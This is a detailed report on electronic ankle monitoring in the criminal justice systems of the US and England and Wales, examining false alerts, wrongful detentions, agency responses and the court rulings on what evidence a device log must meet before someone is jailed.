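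In 2023 and 2024, 268 of the 4,782 people on monitors had such a warrant. Dead batteries accounted for 148 of the warrants and severed devices for 73. The other 47 concerned curfews, forbidden areas and house arrest. The courts cancelled some warrants after hearing a good explanation, such as a battery that had run down by accident.

The headline's 94% overstates compliance, because the figures leave out seven hours of every weekday, for which the courts have no reliable data, and count warrants rather than breaches. The figures do show how hard the default is on homeless people. Someone with nowhere to charge a monitor may also have nowhere to charge a phone. If the monitor's battery dies and nobody can reach the wearer, a warrant follows even if the wearer hasn't gone anywhere forbidden.

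### Thirteen of 52 warrants

The best-known figure on warrants and faulty equipment comes from the Wisconsin investigation, in which reporters examined state records for May 2017. Wearers generated more than 260,000 GPS alerts that month. Corrections staff sorted through 81,000 of them by hand, and the monitoring centre issued 52 arrest warrants. In 13 of those cases, repair records showed that the wearer's equipment had technical problems around the same time.

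Some warrants would coincide with repair requests by chance. Staff filed 135 requests that month, and about 1,500 people were on GPS, so at most 9% of wearers had a request. If faults were unrelated to warrants, about five of the 52 warrants should have coincided with a request. The actual number was nearly three times that, which suggests a connection.

But a connection does not prove that all 13 arrests were wrongful. Most of the repair requests concerned batteries or charging, and a wearer can have a poor battery and also neglect to charge it. Others may have had a faulty device and broken curfew in the same week. Some of the other 39 warrants may also have resulted from errors, because a monitor's location reading can drift in a basement without anyone requesting a repair. The reporters found 14 requests that month about tamper alerts where an inspection found no evidence of tampering,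 which is a felony in Wisconsin.

If all 13 were mistakes, a quarter of the warrants would have been wrong, even though staff would have made only one mistake for every 6,200 alerts they checked by hand.

### The Matthews case

A judge's involvement does not help much if the judge sees only what the monitor recorded. Michael Matthews was awaiting trial in Cook County on seven charges, including murder, over a 2019 shooting. He was confined to his brother's home in the Chicago suburb of Hazel Crest, where he slept in the basement. WTTW News reports that the monitor repeatedly sent alerts that he was away at times when he said he was at home, and that he first dealt with them by talking to the sheriff's dispatchers.

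In July 2021, sheriff's deputies warned him in writing that they suspected tampering. They tested the monitor in the basement and concluded that it worked. Harkins, his lawyer, thought this test later made the allegations look sound to prosecutors. But a test showing that the device worked on one day could not rule out drift in the same basement on another night.

After the tampering allegation, Matthews's brother installed a camera. Matthews tried to stay in view and even slept in front of it in a recliner. The sheriff's office later reported 15 unauthorised absences, but time-stamped footage showed him in the basement during seven of them. He was running on a treadmill in one clip and using his laptop in another, from 9 November, while the monitoring record for that time showed him darting between neighbouring houses and across the subdivision over 13 minutes.

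Cassie Follett, a mapping specialist at DePaul University, examined the record of another alleged absence, on 5 October. It showed Matthews crossing the street, passing through a neighbour's back yard and returning within four minutes. The signal quality was high at the start and end, near the house, but only medium at the farthest point. Follett read this as drift that corrected itself. Any trained reviewer could have found the information that pointed to an error in the monitoring data.

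Judge Peggy Chiampas nevertheless revoked Matthews's bond. According to Harkins, she did so without watching the videos. Matthews spent more than three months in jail before prosecutors told the court that evidence "directly contradicts" the allegations and the judge returned him to monitoring. The footage does not disprove the other eight absences, but it makes the monitor's record much weaker evidence for them. The camera deleted its recordings after 30 days, so Matthews might have been able to answer more of the allegations if he had heard about them sooner.

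The sheriff's office said it had supplied comprehensive information and that prosecutors had decided on their own to seek revocation. It added that its staff were trained to tell technical problems from violations. The judge could not comment on a pending case, but she said in court that monitoring was "not for individuals charged with murder", so the charge itself may have counted against him.

Radiance Ward, a public defender not involved in the case, said that the defence has to show that a client was at home. Most people on monitors do not have a relative who will film them while they sleep. When Matthews left jail, he moved in with his sister, where he was to stay in a family room instead of a basement.

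### When the alert is right and the arrest is wrong

*Recommendation* (2025), by the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, describes a London case that involved no equipment error. A man convicted of stalking was on bail awaiting sentence, and his conditions barred him from the SE16 postcode except for one visit with police to collect his belongings. He told the monitoring service when he would be going, police logged the appointment, and officers went with him. The visit was still recorded as a breach, and police later arrested him.

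He feared losing his job over the arrest. The police took no further action against him, and the IOPC found out about it while investigating his later death.

His tag had correctly placed him inside the zone, so even a perfect receiver would not have prevented the arrest. Officers missed that he had permission to be there, which was already in the police's own log. The Metropolitan Police accepted that officers had made too few enquiries and said its new process sets out what they must do before such an arrest.

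Reducing these errors requires better records rather than better tags. In May 2026, about 21% of orders in the new computer system for England and Wales still contained errors, according to the National Audit Office. Court staff told its auditors that they often type orders during live hearings, under time pressure. A wrong address or curfew hour in an order can make permitted behaviour look like a breach, and every later check will confirm the breach unless someone compares the order with what the judge said.

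### Video calls in Massachusetts

Massachusetts replaced all 3,000 of its GPS devices in 2016, citing poor mobile coverage. Staff in the Massachusetts Probation Service's Warrant Management Unit later began using FaceTime and WhatsApp when checking alerts, to resolve equipment problems with wearers, according to the service's *FY 2024 Annual Report*. Warrants for GPS and alcohol alerts fell by 35% in a year. The number of warrants the service withdrew was 78% lower than in fiscal 2018.

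A video call can settle more than a phone call because the wearer can show staff the strap, the charging light and the room. This makes it harder to lie about being at home and easier to prove it. Staff can also see whether the wearer is charging the device properly. Video calls take minutes and can be introduced without a new law.

The Massachusetts Probation Service's *FY 2025 Annual Report* is less encouraging than it first appears. It states that warrants had fallen 41% since fiscal 2023 and rescinded warrants 73% since fiscal 2018. Both annual reports measure from these same years, so the change between them is easy to work out.

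| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for GPS and alcohol alerts (fiscal 2023 = 100) | 65 | 59 | Down 9% |
| Rescinded warrants (fiscal 2018 = 100) | 22 | 27 | Up 23% |
| People on GPS per month | Over 3,600 | 3,302 | Down about 8% |
| People on alcohol monitors per month | 1,500 | 1,426 | Down 5% |
| Phone contacts about monitoring | Over 780,000 | 682,733 | Down about 12% |

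Warrants continued to fall after the first year, but almost entirely in line with the number of wearers, so the rate per wearer barely changed. The service moved about 3,500 people to new GPS equipment in fiscal 2025 and credits it with reducing alerts and warrants. That may be true, but the annual totals do not yet show much of an effect.

The rise in rescinded warrants is harder to interpret because it could mean that staff made more mistakes or that they corrected more of them, and the total may include warrants unrelated to monitors. The percentages also don't show whether the warrants no longer being issued were the unjustified ones. If staff became more reluctant to issue any warrant, they would have spared some wearers a wrongful arrest but left some real breaches unanswered. Still, the video calls probably caused at least part of the first drop, given its size and timing.

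With about 4,700 people on monitors in an average month, 682,733 phone contacts come to about 144 a year per person, or nearly three a week. A system that relies on talking to people before arresting them needs enough staff to make those calls.

England and Wales are trying to involve the wearer even earlier. The prison and probation service has a prototype that warns people of a breach almost immediately, so that they can correct it themselves. This would help when a battery has died or someone has strayed from their schedule. It would help less in a case like Matthews's, because he was already at home and could not resolve the alert by going there.

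### More breaches than police can answer

Unlike in Wisconsin, the problem for wearers on bail in England and Wales is that the authorities may not respond at all. The government's *Electronic Monitoring Court Bail Protocol* (2023) warns courts not to expect an immediate response to a breach. The contractor reports the details to the police afterwards, and the police assess the report, decide whether to enforce the condition and update Serco. No national target sets how quickly they must do this.

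A review for the justice ministry, which the National Audit Office cites, estimated that there are between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year and that software errors cause 3% to 10% of them. Serco's staff must review every alert. Between 10% and 50% lead to a breach pack, which implies 53,000 to 1.5 million packs a year. Only 20% to 27% of the packs have a recorded outcome, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action".

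That phrase can mean that an officer found the tag was faulty, judged the breach too minor or lacked the time to pursue it. Police also told the auditors that courts often reimpose the same bail conditions after a breach, which gives officers little reason to pursue the next one. The auditors could not verify this because the ministry and the courts service do not routinely analyse how courts respond to breaches.

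On a visit to one police force, the auditors saw breaches ranging from long unmonitored periods for high-risk people to short gaps with technical causes. Staff often appeared to treat them alike. In February 2026, Serco was sending breach packs within 20 hours on average, faster than its contract requires. But speed is of limited use when officers have too many packs, and probation staff found the packs long and hard to interpret.

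The Metropolitan Police has started to sort alerts by risk. Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, a Sky News story from October 2026, describes a pilot that runs until the spring. Officers still review every notification, but they will not act on curfew or battery breaches of less than an hour unless the wearer poses a particular risk, as domestic abusers may. The force deals with more than 100 tag breaches a day and expects the pilot to cut the number that need action by over 15%. The pilot should spare some people an arrest over a brief fault, although the force's stated reason for it is a shortage of officers.

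The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates examined all four police steps in their report of 29 October 2026, along with what police tell victims about breaches and bail hearings. They also inspected probation's use of tags and found a more basic failure in fitting them. EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* reports that staff had fitted only 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags promptly in the 180 cases inspected. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned any equipment as late as five months after monitoring should have begun.

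A person without a tag cannot trigger an alert, so responsibility for spotting a breach shifts to the victim. EconoTimes relays the account of a woman named Michelle, who reported her former partner for two breaches, each of which sent him back to prison for 56 days. He was released again on 15 October without the GPS tag that police had told her to expect. Late fitting can also harm the wearer, who may have to stay at home for long periods waiting for an installer. The inspectorates made 30 recommendations to police leaders, the ministry and the prison and probation service, most of them due within a year.

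People returned to prison on a disputed reading wait longer for a remedy than people on bail. Thu Van Nguyen, the barber with the alcohol tag, waited 14 months for a ruling that his first recall was unlawful. *Enhancing the rehabilitative impact of electronic monitoring* (2025), a briefing from the justice charity Nacro, recommends an expedited review whenever a monitoring breach leads to recall. It also recommends that, in cases that are not urgent, officials consult the professionals who know the person before deciding. Under either proposal, officials could still act at once when someone is in danger.

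### The cost of missing a real breach

Agencies have good reason to arrest people on thin evidence, because some of the breaches they miss end in killings. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism lists several such cases from other states. In Colorado, officials took five days to respond to a tamper alert from a parolee who killed two people, including the head of the state's corrections department. In New York, officials had set their system to notify them only of alerts that lasted more than five minutes. In 2013 a man evaded the system, raped a 10-year-old girl and killed her mother.

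New York used a grace period to filter alerts. Such a filter looks sensible after a long record of nuisance alerts, but reckless after a case like this. The official who approves it will see its failures on the news, but no reports of the arrests it prevented.

A similar failure occurred in New Mexico in August 2021, when a homicide suspect cut off his monitor and was on the run for 24 hours before anyone notified the authorities, because court staff watched the system only during office hours. A month later the courts announced round-the-clock monitoring. Not long before the Albuquerque Journal article, the after-hours staff tracked a defendant to an alleged victim's back yard and called the police, who arrested him there.

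Cook County has done the most to get alerts to a judge quickly. The court cut the threshold for a "major violation" from 48 hours to three hours, and it now sends these alerts to the judge in the case at any hour. Previously, judges got them that quickly only on weekdays. If the judge issues a warrant, the sheriff has agreed to serve it faster, and the court clerk has agreed to list the case within 24 hours.

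These changes were in place before the county's most prominent failure of the year, as Chief Judge Charles Beach was describing them in February. In the spring, a man who was missing from electronic monitoring allegedly robbed a shop. After his arrest, officers took him to hospital, where he allegedly shot two police officers, killing one, John Bartholomew. Baichwal reports that the man was not wearing his ankle monitor when police arrested him. Beach had conceded that the system can follow a person every minute "until they cut the band". With a faster alert, a judge learns sooner that someone has gone, but officers still have to find the person.

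The three-hour rule will also flag people who have not gone anywhere. The 8% of wearers whom the court listed as unaccounted for in May 2026 included people whose devices had dead batteries or had lost their connection, as well as people who had missed curfew. A judge who gets such an alert at three in the morning has little evidence beyond the device's record. Illinois prosecutors must still prove intent, and three hours without a signal from a monitor does not establish it.

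The quick hearing is the part of the reform that most helps wrongly accused wearers, provided the judge looks at their evidence. A hearing within a day would have helped Matthews only if somebody had played the video. Before the change, Cook County's threshold was far more lenient than the hour London police now allow low-risk wearers. The two thresholds have moved in opposite directions and are now fairly close, although a "major violation" in Cook County is not equivalent to police action in London.

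### Does monitoring itself send more people to jail?

Matched studies of defendants in California and New Jersey found more technical violations among people on monitors. Jeffrey Bouffard and H. Daniel Butler of Iowa State University analysed 40 years of cases from one Midwestern state and found a similar pattern among people on probation, according to a summary by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association. People on monitors, especially GPS, were "significantly more likely" to fail to complete their supervision, which can lead to revocation and jail. Many failed because of minor technical violations.

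Selection could again explain part of this, since statistical adjustments can account only for differences that appear in the records. For example, someone may be put on a monitor because an officer thinks they are starting to see old friends again, even if the officer never records that impression.

Even a study without that problem would need to separate two other effects of monitoring. Monitoring adds rules that apply only to monitored people, such as the duty to charge the device. It also reveals breaches that ordinary probation could miss, such as a curfew violation while the officer is asleep. Revocation figures combine both kinds of breach with false alerts that a court accepted. The 40-year period is a further complication because it covers both curfew equipment from the 1980s and modern GPS.

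Bouffard and Butler did not examine new crimes, so their study cannot show whether the extra failures made anyone safer. In English evaluations summarised by the National Audit Office, radio-frequency tags were associated with reoffending that was about eight percentage points lower among people on suspended sentences and 11 points lower among those on community orders. A separate analysis using court convictions found smaller differences. An interim evaluation of alcohol tags for released prisoners found no statistically significant effect on returns to prison.

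These results are compatible with the Iowa State study, because a monitor could discourage burglary and still get its wearer into trouble over a flat battery. A breach that leads to three days in jail in Wisconsin may get no response in England, so one country's revocation figures are a poor guide to another's. Results also differ within the United States. Susan Turner, a criminologist who studied sex offenders on GPS in California, found fewer administrative violations, such as failing to register, but no reduction in sexual or violent offences, which were already rare.

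Researchers also have to decide what to compare monitoring with. English and Welsh courts may tag an adult on bail only if they would otherwise refuse bail. If judges follow that rule, every tagged adult would otherwise have been in custody, so even those jailed over a false alert have spent some time free. American courts monitor some people they would otherwise have released without a device. If a court revokes their release over a dead battery, monitoring has caused them to lose their liberty.

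Randomly assigning monitoring among people whom a court was prepared to release anyway would address selection bias. Researchers would also have to record whether an officer could have known of the breach behind each revocation without the monitor, and whether anything other than the device confirmed it.

### The missing counts

No agency in this comparison appears to publish how many people it has jailed on alerts that later proved wrong. Massachusetts comes closest with its count of rescinded warrants, but that count can include warrants withdrawn before police found the wearer and miss people who spent a night in jail on a warrant that nobody withdrew. New Mexico's courts cancelled some after-hours warrants, but their daytime data are too unreliable to give a full account of violations.

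The gap is wider in England and Wales, where officials do not know how many breaches lead to any enforcement. The ministry still forecasts that its recent reforms will add 4,200 bail breaches a year that need a police response and end in custody, some of them involving tags. Without a current figure, nobody will be able to tell how many of the additional detentions were mistakes, or whether the proportion of mistakes is rising.

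A wrongful detention may not show up in court records, even when everyone involved knows about it. In Matthews's case the prosecutors withdrew their petition, so the file contains no ruling that the monitor was wrong. McCormick's three days in jail ended without a new conviction, but that could also have happened if he had broken the rules and the department had decided to let him off. A useful count would start with every arrest that followed an alert and record how long the person was in custody, whether anyone confirmed the breach, and what evidence there was besides the device's data.

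## What must the state prove before it jails someone on a device's report?

In the United States, the state can usually jail a person on probation or parole soon after an alert if it has reasonable grounds to believe they broke a rule. To revoke their release, it must prove the breach at a later hearing, normally by showing that the breach more likely happened than not. Both standards are much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and courts disagree about whether a monitor's log alone can meet them.

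### Two hearings

The rules come from the case of Morrissey, who pleaded guilty to a false-cheque offence in Iowa in 1967 and was paroled the next year. Seven months later, police arrested him on his parole officer's instructions. A week later, the parole board revoked his parole based on the officer's report, which alleged, among other things, that he had bought a car under a false name. Morrissey said he never had a hearing.

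The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires two hearings. The first takes place soon after the arrest and close to where it happened. Someone not directly involved in the case, such as another parole officer, decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person broke a condition.

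At the second hearing, a neutral body decides whether the breach happened and whether it justifies prison, and gives its reasons in writing. The state must give written notice of the alleged violations and disclose its evidence. The person can speak, call witnesses and question adverse witnesses, unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse.

The Court required an agency to settle the facts before deciding how to respond. For a curfew alert, the agency must establish at the hearing that the wearer was out at 7:20 before considering whether a late return calls for jail.

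In *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the right to preliminary and final revocation hearings to people on probation. It held that the state need not provide a free lawyer in every case, but should normally do so when someone who cannot afford a lawyer requests one and makes a timely, plausible claim that they did not commit the violation. A wearer who says a location reading is wrong would seem to qualify.

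A hearing held after revocation may achieve little. Morrissey's side told the Court that Iowa's board had reversed only one of its 540 most recent revocations after a hearing. The board may have rarely made mistakes, and one member recalled that nearly everyone admitted the violations, but it may also have been reluctant to undo its own decisions. The Court required the hearing to come before the revocation takes effect.

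### Why people wait in jail

Once probable cause is found at the first hearing, the state can hold the person until the second. The Court thought a wait of two months would not be unreasonable. For someone accused of letting a battery run down, that wait may be longer than any sentence the judge would impose.

Federal courts follow a similar procedure for people on supervised release, the period of supervision after a federal prison sentence. A magistrate judge can keep them in custody unless they show, by clear and convincing evidence, that they will not flee or endanger anyone. In one case that reached the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, a magistrate judge in Puerto Rico detained a man under this rule before his preliminary hearing. A wearer in that position has to prove that they are safe to release before the state has proved any wrongdoing.

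The preliminary hearing can still remove a weak accusation. In another case before the First Circuit, probation officers accused a man of making threats and of vandalism. The magistrate dismissed the vandalism allegation because it rested on "second or third[-]layer hearsay", so the government could pursue only the threats at the final hearing. An alert can reach court through as many layers if a vendor's employee reads the log and tells an officer, who then repeats it to the judge.

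People awaiting trial are in a different position, because the law presumes them innocent. Under federal bail law, a judge who revokes release for breaking a condition needs clear and convincing evidence that the person broke it. The judge must also find either that no conditions would keep the public safe and ensure the person returns to court, or that the person is unlikely to obey any conditions. States set their own rules for revoking pretrial release.

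In practice, defendants awaiting trial have sometimes had less protection than parolees. Under *Morrissey*, a convicted parolee is entitled to have someone uninvolved in the case review the grounds for detention. Chicago Appleseed's *Cook County Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) summarises a study that this court-reform group helped carry out for the county. The study found that the sheriff's staff decided by themselves whether to return wearers to jail, a policy it described as "incarcerate first, ask questions later". Staff often failed to tell defence lawyers, which left people in jail for 24 to 48 hours and, in one case, for weeks.

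### Weighing an alert, factor by factor

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits, supplies the general test for how much procedure the government owes someone before depriving them of liberty or property. Courts weigh three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
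3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

An ankle-monitor alert can put someone in jail, and even a short detention can do lasting damage. Cody McCormick lost his job after about three days in a Wisconsin jail. The loss of freedom is most serious for a defendant awaiting trial, who has not been convicted.

The risk of error is high if the procedure relies on the alert alone. In Cook County, 80% of the vendor's alerts were false. Chicago Appleseed reports that 15% of wearers had a false alert on any given day, or about one a week for the average wearer.

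If 80% of alerts are false, an alert picked at random has a 20% chance of being true, well short of the "more likely than not" standard of proof. A judge who knew nothing else would have to rule for the wearer. The alerts that reach a judge are not picked at random, because staff have already dismissed many of them, but this means that much of the proof comes from the staff's checks.

A phone call to the wearer is an inexpensive safeguard that can do much to separate true alerts from false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people who have really left home fail to answer, compared with 10% of people with a false alert. Out of 100 alerts, 20 are true and 80 are false, so 16 wearers with true alerts and 8 with false alerts do not answer.

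- If the wearer does not answer, the chance that the alert is true rises from 20% to 67% (16 ÷ 24).
- If the wearer answers, it falls to about 5% (4 ÷ 76).

The phone call is less informative if the basement that blocks the monitor's signal also blocks the phone's. If 40% of people with false alerts fail to answer, an unanswered call raises the chance of a real breach only to 33% (16 of 48 such calls), and staff would need to check further before they had proof.

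The government's interest depends on the kind of alert. It has a strong interest in acting within minutes when a wearer enters the zone around a victim's home. When a battery goes flat at an address where the wearer has always been found, taking an hour to make calls does little harm. The calls take paid staff time, but jailing the wearer also costs money.

On this reasoning, the state should have to try to confirm a battery, signal or curfew alert before arresting anyone, unless there is a specific sign of danger. For an exclusion-zone alert, it could make the arrest first, provided that an independent person reviewed the evidence very soon afterwards. *Morrissey* does not require a hearing before the arrest.

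### Is a monitor's log hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that one side uses to prove what the statement asserts. Trial courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. *Morrissey* allows revocation hearings to consider letters and affidavits that a trial court would reject.

According to the Third Circuit, hearsay is not automatically admissible when a court revokes supervised release, even though neither the constitutional right to confront witnesses at trial nor the Federal Rules of Evidence apply. In a 2025 case reported in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *4th Circuit* (2025), the appeals court found that a judge had wrongly admitted hearsay without weighing the accused man's interest in questioning the witness. The government must show good cause for denying him that chance.

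Florida has a stricter rule. Its courts can admit hearsay at a probation hearing but cannot revoke probation on hearsay alone, unless it falls within a recognised exception. The relevant exception covers business records, which an organisation makes routinely as part of its work. To use it, the state needs a qualified witness or a formal certificate to explain how the vendor made and kept the record.

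Much of the Florida litigation concerns "bracelet gone" alerts. These come from two-piece monitors and mean that the ankle bracelet is too far from its hand-held tracker. The Florida District Court of Appeal's *James Justin Channell v. State of Florida* (2016) involved a man on probation for child abuse, whose monitor was meant to keep him away from the victim's neighbourhood. The trial judge found four violations based on these alerts and sentenced him to more than 11 months in jail. The appeals court reversed, comparing the evidence to two earlier cases, Ruise's and Edwards's. A few months before, the Florida Fifth District Court of Appeal had overturned a much longer sentence in *Kevin R. Laing v. State* (2016).

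| Wearer | What the device data seemed to show | Evidence from the vendor | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruise, 2010 | He was away from home | An employee explained the system and how it compiled the data | Revocation upheld |
| Edwards, 2011 | He had moved too far from his tracker | A report, with no company witness | Revocation reversed |
| Channell, 2016 | He had moved too far from his tracker | Information in his probation officer's notes, with no company witness | Revocation reversed |
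| Laing, 2016 | His driving logs were false | A company witness, but no data submitted as a business record | Revocation reversed |

Laing had been sent to prison for 15 years. Prosecutors had a 3M representative in the courtroom, but they never submitted a printout of the GPS data or tried to use the business-records exception. His probation officer repeated what she had seen in the system and admitted she had no personal knowledge of where he had been.

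Florida's rule requires better paperwork from the state, but it does not directly address whether a reading was right. If prosecutors had introduced the printout properly, Laing might well have stayed in prison on the same data. The defence can at least question a company witness about signal quality or repairs, which it cannot do with a certificate.

### Can a machine make a statement?

Other courts hold that automatic location data is not hearsay. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Wallace* (2023) arose from a shooting in Norristown. Wallace's companion was on parole and wearing a monitor, and police used its data to work out where both men had been. Wallace argued that the system's output was a human statement because people had programmed it. The court disagreed, holding that hearsay requires an assertion by a person and that the device had collected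 the positions automatically.

The court reasoned that cross-examination cannot test a machine's honesty. The better safeguard is authentication, which may require the side using the data to prove that the system produces accurate results. A concurring opinion from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court drew attention to the people who design and program such equipment, as distinct from its operators.

Pennsylvania's approach makes sense for raw positions, but it could leave a wearer worse off at a revocation hearing. *Wallace* was a criminal trial, where formal rules of evidence applied. If the court at a revocation hearing decides that a log is not hearsay and also relaxes the rules on authentication, the log may go almost untested. Wallace's lawyers complained that neither the vendor's account manager nor the parole officer knew how the GPS system worked. They also said that entering the monitor's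 coordinates into Google Maps gave a different location from the one on the vendor's data sheet.

A log can also mix human and automatic records. In *R.L.G., a Juvenile, vs The State of Florida* (2021), a probation officer in Miami testified to alerts from BI Incorporated that showed a boy on home detention leaving home. The judge held the boy in contempt and sentenced him to 15 days in secure detention. On appeal, the state argued that the alerts were "statements by machines". Florida's Third District Court of Appeal left that question open because nobody had established whether BI's messages were automatic or employees had contributed to them.

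The appeals court reversed the findings that depended on BI's information. It upheld one violation, for a day when the officer had gone to the house and confirmed that the boy was out. One judge dissented in part, arguing that GPS alerts are not hearsay and that all the findings should be upheld.

The visit was more useful than either legal theory because the officer could testify to what he had seen. A programme that sends someone to the door, or at least makes a video call, produces evidence about the wearer as well as the device.

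### Who can vouch for the reading?

Massachusetts courts care more about whether the evidence is reliable enough than about which category it belongs to. The state Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Thissell* (2010) concerned a man on probation for assaulting his wife. He had gone swimming with his monitor after staff told him not to, and a week later he entered the exclusion zones around her home and workplace. The only witness at his hearing was the chief probation officer, who said he was "not an expert" in the technology.

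The state's highest court upheld the revocation. It reasoned that the records were detailed, that staff had made them at the time, and that GPS is generally reliable. It also noted that Thissell had told staff he was at the beach, and that his lawyer had conceded that Thissell drove through the workplace zone on his way to a supermarket.

These admissions make the result convincing, because the court did not have to trust the device alone. The argument from general reliability is much weaker, because GPS can be accurate for most people most of the time and still report the wrong location for one man in a basement. In *Commonwealth v. Davis*, a 2021 attempted-murder case, the same court examined that argument more closely and held that the general reliability of GPS was not enough to admit a particular monitor's speed data.

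The court in *Thissell* also distinguished between positions that equipment generates automatically and notes that employees type into the same file, such as the one recording that Thissell swore at staff. The reliability of the positions depends on whether the equipment works, and that of the notes on whether the employee was accurate and honest. The court recommended that agencies have an official certify GPS records in future, which would help show that a printout is genuine but not that the position on it is correct.

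How much proof of accuracy a court needs should depend on how far the person allegedly moved. Justia's *People v. Rodriguez* summarises a California ruling that upheld the use of a GPS report against a man who was not allowed to leave his county without permission. The report showed repeated trips to other counties and states. GPS drift might place a man across the road from his home, but it would not repeatedly place him in another state. For an alleged absence of 40 metres, the court needs someone who can interpret signal strength and movement, as the mapping specialist did for Michael Matthews's alerts in Cook County. An official who can confirm only how the company stores its data cannot show that the reported location was accurate.

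### Does the wearer have to mean it?

Even an accurate alert may not justify revocation. In Florida, the state must prove that a violation was both wilful and substantial. The Second District Court of Appeal applied this rule to a missed mental health evaluation in *Aribu v. State of Florida* (2025). A violation is not wilful if the person made a reasonable effort to comply but something beyond their control prevented them.

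Daryl Comolli's monitor needed at least four hours of charging a day. He fell short three times in two months, though the device never lost power completely. He testified that his home sometimes had no electricity, that his curfew limited how long he could charge the device elsewhere, and that he could not go to friends' homes where children lived. He sometimes used outdoor sockets at a petrol station or a shopping strip. He also stepped out of range of his tracker twice, once at work and once while gardening, for two or three minutes each time.

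In *Comolli v. State* (2014), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's revocation of Comolli's probation, noting that he had been somewhere he was allowed to be every time staff contacted him about charging his device. The court contrasted his record with that of a man named Soliz, whose revocation it had upheld after 21 "bracelet gone" alerts and 10 battery alarms. Repeated alerts can be evidence of intent, but a faulty device or a home without power also produces them, so a court should ask why they kept happening.

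The case against Channell also failed on this ground. Staff had usually cleared his alerts within a reasonable time, and the trial judge had called most of his behaviour merely "careless". *Probation violations must be proven to be 'willful'* (2019), an account by the advocacy group Women Against Registry, reports that another Florida appeals court applied the same principle to a man who unknowingly crossed a county line as a passenger in a car. His monitor should have warned him, but someone had left its alerts switched off.

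Virginia can be much harsher. Its probation law bars jail for a first technical violation and allows at most 14 days for a second, but it counts only violations on a statutory list as technical, a narrower definition than this report uses. In *Wayne Anthony Ward v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Virginia held that low-battery and "bracelet gone" breaches are not on that list. A judge had ordered the GPS monitoring, so the supervising officer's rules on charging and carrying the equipment became part of the judge's order.

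Ward received a year in custody. He admitted curfew breaches and positive drug tests, officers could not find him for a week, and he was not wearing his monitor when police arrested him. But the trial judge had classed every violation except those involving GPS as technical. Under the appeals court's reading, failing to charge a monitor can expose someone to more jail time than testing positive for cocaine. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, though they may find it persuasive.

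### Illinois's reforms

In Illinois, the Pretrial Fairness Act and related reforms require prosecutors to prove intent to convict someone of escape for leaving the permitted area. They also set a higher standard for imposing monitors on people awaiting trial, require judges to review each person's monitoring every 60 days, and guarantee wearers time outside the home for errands such as shopping and medical appointments.

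Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* evaluates the act's results in Cook County, using sheriff's office data and interviews with former wearers and lawyers. The change to escape charges was the clearest success. The researchers found that it reduced the number of charges and made people less likely to plead guilty out of fear of a long detention. It also let wearers dispute common false alerts without going straight to jail.

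Judges rarely started the 60-day reviews on their own initiative and often treated them as formalities. Wearers got their two guaranteed days of movement a week but found it hard to get more, and judges rarely took work or caring responsibilities into account. Illinois also gives people credit towards a later sentence for time on a monitor, but some judges allowed it only for curfews of at least 12 hours a day.

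Chicago Appleseed both evaluates monitoring and campaigns against it. It calls monitoring "a deeply harmful mechanism of control" and wants prosecutors to request it less often. It criticised the reviews rather than simply declaring the reforms a success, but interviews with people who had worn monitors or represented wearers will naturally bring out the programme's drawbacks. The number of people on monitors in the county has also fallen from a peak of about 5,000 in 2021, which would reduce escape charges even without a new law. Comparing the rate of charges per wearer before and after the law changed would provide better evidence.

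Local officials resisted some of the reforms. In *Cook County judges are violating the SAFE-T Act's electronic monitoring reforms* (2022), the civil-rights lawyer Manes counted at least 38 court orders in the first four months that denied people the movement the law guaranteed. Manes also writes that the sheriff's office refused one man on a monitor the two days of movement because he already had permission to go to work, and that he got them after he lost his job.

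The intent requirement applies only to the new criminal charge. A judge can still issue a warrant or reconsider someone's release after an unexplained absence, so a person may avoid an escape conviction but spend time in custody over a false alert.

### The case for detaining people quickly

*Morrissey* recognised that the state has "an overwhelming interest" in returning a parolee to prison without a new criminal trial if he has broken his conditions. A court has already convicted him, and the state took the risk of releasing him early on the understanding that he would follow the rules. If every disputed alert required an engineer to testify, agencies might release fewer people. The Court cited studies suggesting that fair hearings did not have that effect, but it was not considering hearings about GPS equipment.

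Speed matters most to victims, who cannot wait for a mapping specialist to study the signal when a wearer enters an exclusion zone. A wearer who intends harm may also cut off the device or let its battery die, and staff cannot at first tell the resulting alerts from innocent ones.

Manes reports that Chicago's mayor and police superintendent blamed monitoring, and the new freedom of movement, for increases in some crimes. He counters that fewer than 1% of the roughly 3,500 people on monitors were arrested for violent crimes. Arrest figures leave out crimes that police never solved, but this one still weighs against jailing everyone whose monitor stops sending a signal.

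False alerts also harm victims. The Cook County study found that false alerts limited how well GPS protected people from domestic violence. Survivors said that the programme disrupted their housing and work, and that staff sometimes gave a defendant the victim's address. A victim who gets repeated warnings about a man who never left home may be slower to react to a real one. The case for acting quickly on alerts is therefore strongest where the agency has already reduced false alerts and a prompt hearing can release people arrested by mistake.

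### When can a court order the monitor itself?

Other challenges use the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches to contest the decision to impose a monitor. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Supreme Court held that attaching a tracking device to a person's body without consent is a search. It left lower courts to decide when such a search is reasonable.

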